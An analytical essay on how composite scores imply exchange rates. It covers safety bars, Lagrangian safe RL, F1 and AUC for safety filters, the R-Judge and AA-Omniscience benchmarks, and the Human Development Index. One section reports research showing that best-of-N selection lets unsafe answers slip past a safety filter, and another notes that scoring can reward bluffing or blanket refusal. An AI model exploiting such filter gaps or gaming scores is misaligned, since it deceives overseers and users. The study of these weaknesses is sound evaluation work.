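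Lonkar applies the bar to the upper confidence limit because a measured rate can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the bar is a safety score of 88 on a 400-case test. A system whose true score is 86.5 would pass on its measured score about one time in five. If a developer tested ten such versions and the results were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one passed.

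### Lexical priority

A minimum safety bar implies an unlimited exchange rate for safety gains that lift a system to the bar, and a rate of zero for gains above it. If the bar is 88, a system that scores 87 on safety fails however capable it is, and a system already at 88 can't make up for even one lost capability point by becoming safer. A safety gain that leaves a system below 88 still doesn't qualify it.

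Full lexical priority goes further by ranking systems first by safety and then, only among systems with equal safety, by capability. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function, even a discontinuous one, can represent such an ordering when both measures vary continuously. If one did, then at each safety level a system with a capability of 100 would have a higher value than a system with a capability of 0, leaving a gap between the two values. The gaps for different safety levels could not overlap, because every safer system ranks above every less safe one. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers) that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more safety levels than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

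The problem doesn't arise in actual tests, because they have finitely many possible results. If safety (S) moves in whole points and capability (C) runs from 0 to 100, the formula 101 × S + C reproduces the dictionary order, with an implied rate of 101 capability points per safety point. A bar is even easier to represent. It only requires adding a bonus of more than 100 to the capability score of every system that passes, though the resulting function is discontinuous at the bar.

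### How the price returns

A developer who faces a safety bar still gives up capability for safety. Suppose developers can build any system on the frontier used earlier, C = 98 − 0.08 × (S − 75)², and the bar is at 88. The developer will stop exactly at the bar, with a capability score of 84.5. At that point, capability falls by 0.16 × 13, or 2.08, points per additional safety point. This is the shadow price of the bar, the rate at which capability would rise if the evaluator lowered the bar slightly. A weighted sum with an exchange rate of 2.08 would lead to the same system.

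Safe reinforcement learning often finds this price during training. The developer sets a limit d on expected harm H and wants the highest expected reward R that respects it. The Lagrangian method combines them into

R − λ × (H − d),

where λ is the price of harm. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With λ fixed, adjust the model to increase the combined objective.
2. If harm is above the limit, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ, but never below zero.

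In the frontier example, a λ of 1 leads to a safety score of 81.25, which is below the minimum, so λ rises. A λ of 3 leads to 93.75, which is above the minimum, so λ falls. λ settles at 2.08. If λ falls to zero, the model would have met the minimum even without the constraint.

Developers also use this method to choose between finished answers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes work by Chittepu and colleagues (2026), who use a Lagrangian reward to select among a model's candidate answers under a limit on expected harm. Because the limit applies to average harm, an occasional severely harmful answer can pass if the others are harmless enough.

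A shadow price depends on the available technology, unlike a rate an evaluator chooses. If better training halved the capability lost at each safety level, making the frontier C = 98 − 0.04 × (S − 75)², the shadow price at the bar would fall to 1.04. The developer would stay at a safety score of 88 and raise capability to 91.2. Under a weighted sum with a fixed rate of 2.08, the developer would raise safety to 100 and accept a capability score of 73. With a bar, developers have no reason to use better methods to increase safety unless the evaluator raises the bar.

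### Searching for answers that pass

A zero rate above the bar is especially risky when the safety test is imperfect. Wachi and colleagues studied constrained best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers, a safety filter rejects some, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. They call it safety hacking when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

The experiment used 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 was the filter, and a separate classifier judged whether the selected answer was actually safe. With a reward model called Beaver, 9.1% of selected answers were unsafe when N, the number of candidate answers, was 1, and 13.4% were unsafe when N was 256. With another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

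The filter and the candidates were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, only 1.6% of selections were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. The other unsafe selections, 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, had higher rewards than a safe answer that had also passed. When harmful answers that pass the filter also tend to earn the highest rewards, a larger search finds more of them.

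Wachi and colleagues prove that choosing an unsafe answer can become almost certain as the number of candidates grows. If 1% of candidates pass the filter, are unsafe and score higher than any safe answer could, the chance of choosing one is about 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny, because choosing the top score favors the unsafe answers that the filter missed. They also tested a gentler selection method that stays closer to the ordinary mix of answers that pass. This method limits how much the risk grows but does not remove unsafe answers from that mix, and with Skywork it did slightly worse than choosing the top answer (8.7% unsafe against 6.8%).

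These results cover one small model and one main filter, on prompts meant to cause harm. They still show that passing a bar set on a proxy does not guarantee passing one set on harm itself, and that the proxy may need retesting at the amount of search the developer will use.

### Strict ranking and the objections to it

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that strictly ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task in a model's own choices ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal). Under the code, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page document is intended to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it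 a constitution of sorts in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

A zero-credit benchmark cannot test whether a model follows this ranking, because it gives zero both to a model that fails a task and to one that completes it by breaking a rule. Under the draft code, failure clearly ranks higher. To match the code, a score would have to put every violation below an honest failure, for instance by using negative values as the CoSA score does.

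The main objection to ranking safety strictly above capability is that safety can crowd out everything else. Under full lexical priority, cutting the harm rate from 1.00% to 0.99% would justify any loss of capability, and a system that refused all work would be hard to beat. Capability would count only when systems tied exactly on safety, which is rare. The philosopher John Rawls, who ranked basic liberties above economic gains, recognised this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought such a ranking could work only if the higher principle made limited demands that people could fully meet. A minimum safety bar fits that condition better than a requirement to maximise safety.

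Strict ranking also gives no guidance when both options carry a risk of harm. An agent that declines to update a patient's medication breaks no rule about acting without confirmation, but the delay may harm the patient. If the evaluator counts only harmful actions as safety failures, it records that harm as lost capability and ranks it below every safety consideration.

These objections have less force for a model's own decisions than for a ranking of models. If a model may break rules whenever the benefit seems large enough, it can misjudge the benefit, or a user can mislead it. A fixed order of priority is easier to check, and it is harder to talk a model out of following it. An evaluator comparing finished systems has more time and evidence, and can consider how much capability is lost for a gain in safety.

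Someone still has to set the safety bar, as regulators set legal limits on risk. On the original frontier, raising it from 88 to 95 would lower capability by 18.5 points. An evaluator who knows this and leaves the bar at 88 is valuing the seven safety points at less than 18.5 capability points, or less than about 2.6 each.

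## Error-rate formulas whose exchange rate changes from model to model

A safety bar at 88 is the same for every system, but many error measures are fractions whose denominator depends on what the system did. For example, precision is the share of a filter's alarms that were justified, so its denominator is the number of alarms that filter raised. When a score includes such a fraction, two models that take the same test can have very different exchange rates between the same two errors.

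### What F1 trades

A classifier that screens messages for unsafe content misses some unsafe messages and flags some harmless ones. Its safety score is the share of unsafe messages it catches, known as recall or the true positive rate. Its capability score is the share of harmless messages it lets through, which is one minus the false positive rate.

ROC (receiver operating characteristic) space is a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. *The Geometry of ROC Space* (Flach, 2003) draws lines on this graph along which a metric keeps the same value. These "isometrics" are indifference curves, and their slope at each point shows how the metric trades misses against false alarms there. Flach distinguishes this slope from the one a user wants, which depends on how common each kind of message is and how bad each error is. If false alarms become three times as bad, the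 slope the user wants becomes three times as steep.

For plain accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, the isometrics are parallel straight lines, and one more catch always makes up for one more false alarm. F1, which is popular when one class is rare, works differently. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or in counts

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe messages caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of unsafe messages missed. The test set fixes the total number of unsafe messages, U = TP + FN, so the formula is also 2TP ÷ (TP + FP + U). The exchange rate follows in three steps.

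1. One more catch raises F1 by 2(FP + U) ÷ (TP + FP + U)².
2. One more false alarm lowers it by 2TP ÷ (TP + FP + U)².
3. Dividing the first by the second gives (FP + U) ÷ TP, which equals 2 ÷ F1 − 1 false alarms per catch.

Suppose a test has 100 unsafe and 100 harmless messages. A weak filter that catches 40 unsafe messages and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 of 0.5. It would keep that score with 41 catches and 23 false alarms, so its rate is 3 capability points per safety point. A strong filter with 90 catches and 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.9 and a rate of 1.2. Yet blocking a harmless message causes the same inconvenience under either filter, and missing an unsafe one does the same harm.

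The rate also determines how readily a filter should flag a message. Most classifiers produce a probability, and the operator picks the threshold above which the filter flags the message. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve.

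| Best achievable F1 | False alarms per extra catch | Flag a message if its chance of being unsafe is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 50% |

Under F1, the threshold for flagging an item depends on the other items in the test, whereas with a fixed penalty for each error it would depend only on the penalties. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. The classifier should flag it if it is the item most likely to be positive in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, because the threshold is then about one third.

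A classifier that has no information, and so gives every item the same probability, maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare the positives are. Lipton and colleagues studied this problem in software that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the software lacks the information it needs to predict a rare label, maximising the average F1 across labels means applying that label often. Tuning a safety filter to maximise its average F1 over many categories of harm would likewise encourage over-flagging in the categories it is worst at recognising.

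### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge is a benchmark that shows a model records of AI agents at work and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its headline metric is F1. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, included it in an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks and worked out what a judge would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. Such a judge has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, π. Its F1 is therefore

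2π ÷ (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are labeled unsafe, so a model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Of the 21 models that gave valid verdicts, five scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The models above that line are also hard to tell apart by F1. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records as safe, more than any other model, but it missed many unsafe ones and its F1 was 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the safe records, so an agent it supervised would set off alarms almost constantly. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that it also flagged nearly every unsafe record, which gives an F1 of just under 0.70. The two models differ much more in balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records judged correctly. O3-mini gets 0.76 and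 Llama-3.1-8B gets 0.52, compared with 0.5 for the constant answer.

The size of the problem depends on the share of records that are unsafe. If 10% were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score an F1 of 0.18, and at 1% it would score 0.02. Wang and colleagues describe this weakness as a known property of F1 and present its consequence for this benchmark as their contribution.

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) reports that a common way to raise the F-score of language-processing systems was to make them guess. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a system that always answers "noun" has 100% recall, 90% precision and an F1 of 0.95. Powers also points out that the formula leaves out true negatives, which for a safety filter are the harmless messages it correctly leaves alone. He accepts this omission for document search, where the irrelevant documents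 are countless and nobody cares about them. It is harder to accept for a safety filter, because the harmless messages come from its ordinary users.

In F1's favour, accuracy has the opposite weakness when unsafe items are rare. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate. For this reason, *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015) keeps F1 but rescales it so that a classifier that labels every item positive scores 0.5 whatever the mix of items. This makes a poor score easier to spot, but within one test the rescaled version ranks classifiers exactly as F1 does, so the exchange rates stay the same.

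Balanced accuracy gives every classifier the same exchange rate, which depends on the mix of harmless and unsafe items in the test set. Catching one more unsafe item offsets as many false alarms as there are harmless items per unsafe item. That number is 0.9 on R-Judge and would be 99 if 1% of items were unsafe. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) considered costs set this way, in inverse proportion to how common each class is, and called them almost certainly inappropriate because people choose them for convenience without considering how serious each error is.

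### The dispute over AUC

Hand mainly criticized the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a metric that seems not to require deciding how bad a missed unsafe message is relative to a false alarm. As an operator lowers a filter's threshold, the filter catches more unsafe messages but raises more false alarms, and the ROC curve plots this tradeoff. The AUC is 1 for a filter that separates the two classes perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Evaluators like it because they do not have to choose a threshold.

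Hand showed that AUC nevertheless contains a set of costs, and that each classifier has a different one. His argument runs as follows.

1. An operator who knows how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm can choose the threshold with the lowest total loss.
2. An evaluator who doesn't know this ratio can take the lowest loss at every possible ratio and average the results, giving more weight to the ratios that seem more plausible.
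3. AUC is equivalent to one such average. The weights come from picking thresholds in proportion to how often the classifier's own scores fall there.
4. Each threshold is optimal for some ratio of costs, but which one depends on the classifier. So the weights on the ratios differ from classifier to classifier.

For example, suppose one filter mostly gives calibrated estimates near 10% or 90%, while another mostly gives calibrated estimates near 40% or 60%. A threshold of 10% is optimal if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. The first filter's AUC therefore mainly reflects its losses when one error is about nine times as bad as the other, and the second filter's when one error is about 1.5 times as bad. Hand compared this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.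 He argued that the seriousness of a missed threat must depend on the problem, not on the filter.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same fixed weights to average every classifier's lowest losses, with the most weight on equal costs. He recommended that researchers who have a view about the costs use their own weights and also report the standard H measure.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from an assumption in Hand's first step, that operators always choose the best threshold. They thought this too optimistic. Many users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They instead picked a test item at random, used its score as the threshold, and drew the costs independently, with every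 cost proportion equally likely. When misses and false alarms have equal weight on average, the expected loss is

(1 − AUC) ÷ 2 + 1/4,

for every classifier. On this reading, ranking by AUC applies the same costs throughout. They also noted that nobody disputes AUC as a measure of how well a classifier puts items in order.

The reply makes AUC consistent, but it assumes an unusual operator who sets the threshold without looking at the costs. Under this assumption, even a perfect classifier has an expected loss of 1/4, all of it from badly chosen thresholds. Someone running a safety filter usually has at least a rough idea that a miss is worse than a false alarm and will set the threshold accordingly, so Hand's objection still applies in that case. Flach and colleagues offer such users their own alternative to AUC, the area under a curve of lowest losses, which also applies one set of weights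 to all classifiers.

The choice matters because one classifier is not usually better at every threshold. Hand cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues (1998) in which one classifier was better at every threshold on only one of ten datasets. On the other nine, the ranking depended on the relative weight given to misses and false alarms. An evaluator who can state that weight, such as one miss being as bad as 20 false alarms, can skip the averaging and compare losses at that ratio.

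### Two scores from one test of knowledge

Ratios of this kind also appear in tests of whether chatbots make things up. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. They gave the models no search tools and told them to answer only when confident, because declining to answer was better than being wrong. A grading model sorted the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, for instance, 24.8 was correct, 25 was partially correct and 28.0 was incorrect.

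The harm here is a confident false statement. The headline metric, now called the net score, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. One fewer wrong answer always offsets one fewer correct answer, so the exchange rate is 1 for every model. If a model has probability p of being right, answering changes its expected score by p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 50%.

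Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. They list this as a limitation, though even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. The silent model's rank is also easier to defend than the constant answer's result on R-Judge, because if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than one that never answers.

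Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which has a different denominator. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

This error rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. It is useful for describing behaviour because a model doesn't automatically score better by knowing more.

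The hallucination rate causes trouble when it is added to other scores. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the benchmark, also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on knowledge, coding, science and office work. Some of the index's components have the zero-credit rules described earlier. The index adds accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and one minus the hallucination rate, instead of using the net score. Each of these two terms had a weight of 6.25% when version 4.0 appeared in January 2026, VentureBeat reported. Since June 2026, accuracy has had twice the weight of the other term, according to Artificial Analysis's version history. The weights were 8% and 4% at first, then 10% and 5% from September. Version 5.0 kept the 10% and 5% weights.

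The two formulas can rank models differently on the same answers. VentureBeat gives 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, and 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. At these rates, Gemini would answer about 540 of 1,000 questions correctly and 405 incorrectly, while Claude would answer 430 correctly and 331 incorrectly. Gemini had the better net score, 13 to 10. But Claude earned 5.3 index points from the two components in version 4.0 of the index and Gemini earned 4.1, a gap of 1.2 on an index whose margin of error the firm put at less than 1%. Claude would also lead 6.4 to 6.0 under the later weights. Gemini's 110 extra correct answers came with 74 extra wrong ones, so it is the better model only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth less than about 1.5 correct answers.

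### When one more correct answer lowers the score

Artificial Analysis does not publish an exchange rate for these components, but one follows from its definitions. Let c be the share of questions answered correctly and h the hallucination rate. The share answered incorrectly is then i = h × (1 − c), and the two components contribute

V = w_c × c + w_h × (1 − h), with h = i ÷ (1 − c).

Now suppose that a model learns a fact and gives a correct answer where it used to abstain.

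1. Accuracy rises, which adds w_c per unit of c.
2. The number of wrong answers, i, stays the same, but the denominator 1 − c shrinks. The hallucination rate therefore rises, by i ÷ (1 − c)², or h ÷ (1 − c), per unit of c.
3. The net effect is w_c − w_h × h ÷ (1 − c).

The second term can be larger than the first. With Gemini's figures, about 55 of 1,000 questions got a partial answer or none. If ten of these became correct, accuracy would rise by one point, from 54% to 55%. The hallucination rate would rise by almost two points, from 88% to 90%, because the same 405 wrong answers would be divided by 450 questions not answered correctly instead of 460. Under equal weights, the model's score would fall even though it made no new mistakes.

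The opposite move, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention, adds w_h ÷ (1 − c). Comparing the two effects gives the break-even probability, the confidence above which answering a doubtful question raises the expected score:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Index points per extra point of correct answers, weights 6.25% and 6.25% | −0.057 | −0.001 |
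| Index points per extra point of correct answers, weights 10% and 5% | +0.004 | +0.049 |
| Break-even confidence, weights 6.25% and 6.25% | none | about 100% |
| Break-even confidence, weights 10% and 5% | 96% | 64% |
| Break-even confidence, net score | 50% | 50% |

Under the original weights, Gemini 3 Pro could not gain by answering a question it had skipped, even if it was certain of the answer, and Claude would have gained practically nothing. Under the later weights, both models gain from extra correct answers. Avoiding one wrong answer is worth about 1.8 correct answers for Claude and about 25 for Gemini (anywhere from 18 to 40, because the reported figures are rounded), though a wrong answer presumably harms users of either model about equally.

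Equal weights also gave too much credit for abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would have had a hallucination rate of zero and earned the full 6.25 index points for it, more than Gemini's 4.1 or Claude's 5.3, though it would have done badly on the rest of the index. With the later weights, that model would get 5 points, and both Gemini and Claude would get more.

These comparisons use the models' answers from January and change only the weights. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions too. The version of the test used since October 2026 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. The firm warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable.

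The new version has the same problem. In the standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Replacing one percentage point of its abstentions with correct answers would change its index by about −0.007 points, although rounding could bring this up to zero. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. The same improvement would raise its index by 0.087 points, and its break-even confidence is 58%.

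Doubling the relative weight on accuracy reduced the fault but did not remove it. With equal weights, turning an abstention into a correct answer lowers the score whenever accuracy and the hallucination rate add up to more than 100%. With accuracy weighted twice as heavily, it does so only if the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions not answered correctly, which requires an accuracy above 50%. The most accurate models that Jackson and colleagues tested reached 39%, but today's leaders are above 50%.

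How much this matters in practice depends on whether a model's new correct answers replace abstentions or bluffs. If the model learns facts at random, they replace some of each. When they do so in proportion, the hallucination rate stays constant and each correct answer earns its full weight. Gemini 3 Pro bluffed so often that most new knowledge would have replaced wrong answers. The distortion is more serious when developers decide how sure a model must be before it answers, which they can adjust directly. Under the formula, one model must be nearly certain for answering to improve its score, while another needs only moderate confidence on the same question.

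The index could give every model the same exchange rate, w_h ÷ w_c, by using wrong answers as a share of all questions. The hallucination rate could still appear beside the index as a description of each model's behavior.

### Stating the price in advance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the penalty for errors in the test instructions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Under the proposal, each question comes with a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. The model is also told that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

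That charge makes the instruction honest. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

| Confidence target | Points lost per error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The first row is ordinary grading, and the second is the net score in AA-Omniscience. The number of points lost per error is also the exchange rate, measured in correct answers per error avoided, and it is the same for every model.

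By their own description, Jackson and colleagues told models that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that took this to mean it should answer only when at least 90% certain would skip many questions where answering would raise its expected net score. It would lose points for misjudging how heavily errors are penalised, even if its knowledge and calibration were excellent. Kalai and colleagues argue that with an explicit confidence target, one model can be the best at every level of caution. Without one, a model tuned for a mild penalty will do worse under a severe one, and vice versa.

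Stating the exchange rate also lets readers see when a ranking depends on it. At a target of 50%, Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5. At 60% the two are almost level, and at 75% Claude leads, with −56 to Gemini's −67. Neither model was given such a target, and both would probably have answered fewer questions if they had been.

Someone still has to choose the target t, and using one value for a whole test penalizes a wrong historical date as much as a wrong dose of medicine. But each question's instructions include the target, so a test can set it at 50% for the date and 99% for the dose.

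## The Human Development Index and the dispute over implied values

When an index doesn't state its exchange rate, people have to calculate the rate before they can debate it. Economists did this for the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used to rank countries since 1990. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who conceived the index, wanted a single number as simple as national income that reflected more of people's lives. The index includes both income and life expectancy, so its formula fixes how much extra income makes up for a lost year of life. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion (2010), then director of research at the World Bank, calculated that the formula implied a value of 51 cents for a year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, and he urged UNDP to make such trade-offs explicit.

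### From the formula to 51 cents

The HDI has three components: life expectancy at birth, schooling and national income per person. UNDP rescales each to run from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum. It takes the logarithm of income first, because an extra dollar does less for people who already have many. Until 2010, the index was the plain average of the three rescaled components. Since then it has been their geometric mean,

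HDI = (I_L × I_S × I_Y)^(1/3),

where I_S is the schooling index and the other two are

I_L = (L − L_min) ÷ (L_max − L_min)

I_Y = ln(Y ÷ Y_min) ÷ ln(Y_max ÷ Y_min).

L is life expectancy in years, and Y is annual income per person in dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The exchange rate is easiest to derive from the logarithm of the index, which gives the same rate.

1. One more year of life expectancy raises ln(HDI) by 1 ÷ (3 × (L − L_min)).
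2. One more dollar of income raises it by 1 ÷ (3 × Y × ln(Y ÷ Y_min)).
3. Dividing the gain from a year by the gain from a dollar gives the value of a year, Y × ln(Y ÷ Y_min) ÷ (L − L_min).

*Human Development Report 2010* (Klugman, 2010) lists an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47.0 years for Zimbabwe, with minimums of $163 and 20 years. The implied value of a year of life is therefore 176 × ln(176 ÷ 163) ÷ 27, or $0.50. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) gives $0.51, and rounding in the published inputs can explain the one-cent difference. Ravallion pointed out that a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person but shortened average life expectancy by a year would make Zimbabwe count as more developed.

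Under a plain average, the same steps give Y × ln(Y_max ÷ Y_min) ÷ (L_max − L_min). With the 2010 maximums of $108,211 and 83.2 years, that is 10.3% of income in every country.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, plain average | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47.0 | $18 | $0.50 |
| Liberia | $320 | 59.1 | $33 | $5.52 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76.0 | $8,170 | $8,780 |

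These results agree with Ravallion's, which were $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. He also found that the switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. The new value divided by the old one equals I_Y ÷ I_L, so the value falls wherever a country's income index is below its life expectancy index. The value rose in Equatorial Guinea, which combines oil wealth with low life expectancy, and a year there was worth 16% of income.

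The value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although income was only 460 times as high. Under the plain average, a year would have been worth the same share of income everywhere, so its value would also have been 460 times as high.

Zimbabwe's figure is so low partly because UNDP set the minimum income at the lowest in its data, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. That put its income index at 0.012, and in a geometric mean, a small gain in a component near zero outweighs large losses elsewhere. With schooling unchanged, a 3% rise in income, or about $5 a head, would have made up for a fall in life expectancy from 47 years to 39.5. With a minimum income of $100, a year of life expectancy would have been worth $3.69, which is still only 2% of income.

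### The dispute over what the figure means

In December 2010, the economist Bill Easterly and his co-author Laura Freschi publicised Ravallion's figures and complained that the new formula made Africa look worse. Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that Africa's average had fallen only from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%.

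His main defence was that the HDI is "an index of capabilities", meaning people's real opportunities to lead lives they find meaningful, and not a measure of welfare. On this reading, the rate between income and life expectancy shows how much each contributes to those opportunities. Extra income contributes a great deal while people lack food, shelter and clothing, but very little after that, so the dollar equivalent of a year of life must be far higher in rich countries. He argued that because societies also value things other than capabilities, nobody can infer from the HDI how much income or a long life is worth in itself.

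He also defended the geometric mean itself. He argued that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, and that a plain average gives it no reason to.

Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found these positions hard to reconcile. According to him, Rodríguez considered the trade-offs irrelevant to the index and thought it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Rodríguez's position was narrower. He objected to calling the rate the value of longevity, and he called only Easterly and Freschi's phrase "value of life" mathematically incorrect, since a year of life is not a whole life.

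Ravallion's central objection also applies to the narrower position. Rodríguez had praised the new formula for how it lets one component substitute for another, and substitution, as Ravallion wrote, is "all about its tradeoffs". A designer who changes a formula to get better exchange rates can hardly treat the resulting rates as irrelevant.

Reading the index as a measure of capabilities does not make the figure for Zimbabwe plausible either. On that reading, an extra 51 cents of income a year expands people's opportunities as much as another year of life expectancy does. Over a life of 47 years, 51 cents a year adds up to $24, about seven weeks' income, and it is hard to see how that could give a person as many opportunities as another year of life.

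Zimbabwe also tests the argument about epidemics, because HIV had cut its life expectancy from around 60 to 47. The new formula responds in the right direction, since at the same income it values an extra year of life at 34 cents when life expectancy is 60 and at 50 cents when it is 47. But the old formula valued the year at $18 in both cases.

Ravallion replied that the logarithm of income could not be the whole explanation, because the weight on longevity itself had fallen. The 2010 inputs support him. In Zimbabwe, the switch to the new index cut the effect of an extra year of life on the index by about two thirds. It also made the effect of an extra dollar about twelve times as large, which accounts for more of the change in the implied value of a year. The old index used the logarithm too, so the logarithm can explain why the value of a year varied 460-fold between countries under that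 index, but not why the variation grew to 17,000-fold under the new one.

### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

Rodríguez complained that the critics had offered no principled alternative. Ravallion did have a formula to propose, a generalisation of the old index that the economist Satya Chakravarty had published in 2003. It raises each component to a power r between 0 and 1 and then averages them:

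V = (I_L^r + I_S^r + I_Y^r) ÷ 3.

Income enters without a logarithm, so I_Y is now (Y − Y_min) ÷ (Y_max − Y_min). This ranks countries as a power mean with p = r would, somewhere between the geometric mean and the plain average. The value of a year is

((Y_max − Y_min) ÷ (L_max − L_min)) × (I_Y ÷ I_L)^(1−r).

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still define the HDI as a geometric mean, but the income scale now runs from $100 to $75,000 and the life expectancy scale from 20 to 85 years. The figures below compare the two formulas by applying these limits to the 2023 data in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), with r set at 0.5 for illustration.

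| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, HDI | Value of a year, Chakravarty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $688 | 57.6 | $35 | $134 |
| Zimbabwe | $3,511 | 62.8 | $292 | $303 |
| Japan | $47,775 | 84.7 | $4,560 | $920 |
| United States | $73,650 | 79.3 | $8,200 | $1,200 |

The lower minimum income and Zimbabwe's higher recorded income have removed the most startling figure. Under the HDI, an extra year of life expectancy is still worth about 230 times as much in the United States as in South Sudan, while income is 107 times as high. Under the Chakravarty formula, the extra year is worth only nine times as much.

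Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. For example, Japanese people live 9.4 years longer than Bruneians and have more schooling, while Brunei has a much higher income. The HDI ranks Japan 23rd and Brunei 60th, but the Chakravarty formula with r at 0.5 puts Brunei ahead, by 0.918 to 0.907. At Japan's position, that formula treats a year of life as equivalent to only $920 of income, so Brunei's income lead of more than $27,000 can offset many years of life.

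The rankings come from the same exchange rates, so the two cannot really be separated. Chakravarty's formula raises the value of a year of life where people are poorest and lowers it where they are rich, so a reader who looks only at poor countries will notice only the improvement. Checking a composite's exchange rate at one or two points is therefore not enough. Zambrano traced the odd trade-offs and rankings to particular axioms behind each index, and showed how to build an index without them by using the public's views on what the trade-offs should be.

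UNDP's index counts income only up to $75,000, a level that nine countries exceeded in 2023. In those countries, extra income cannot offset any loss of life expectancy, and Norway could lose a third of its income without any change in its score. The United States is so close to the limit that extra income could offset only about two months of lost life expectancy.

### A year in a poor country and a year in a rich one

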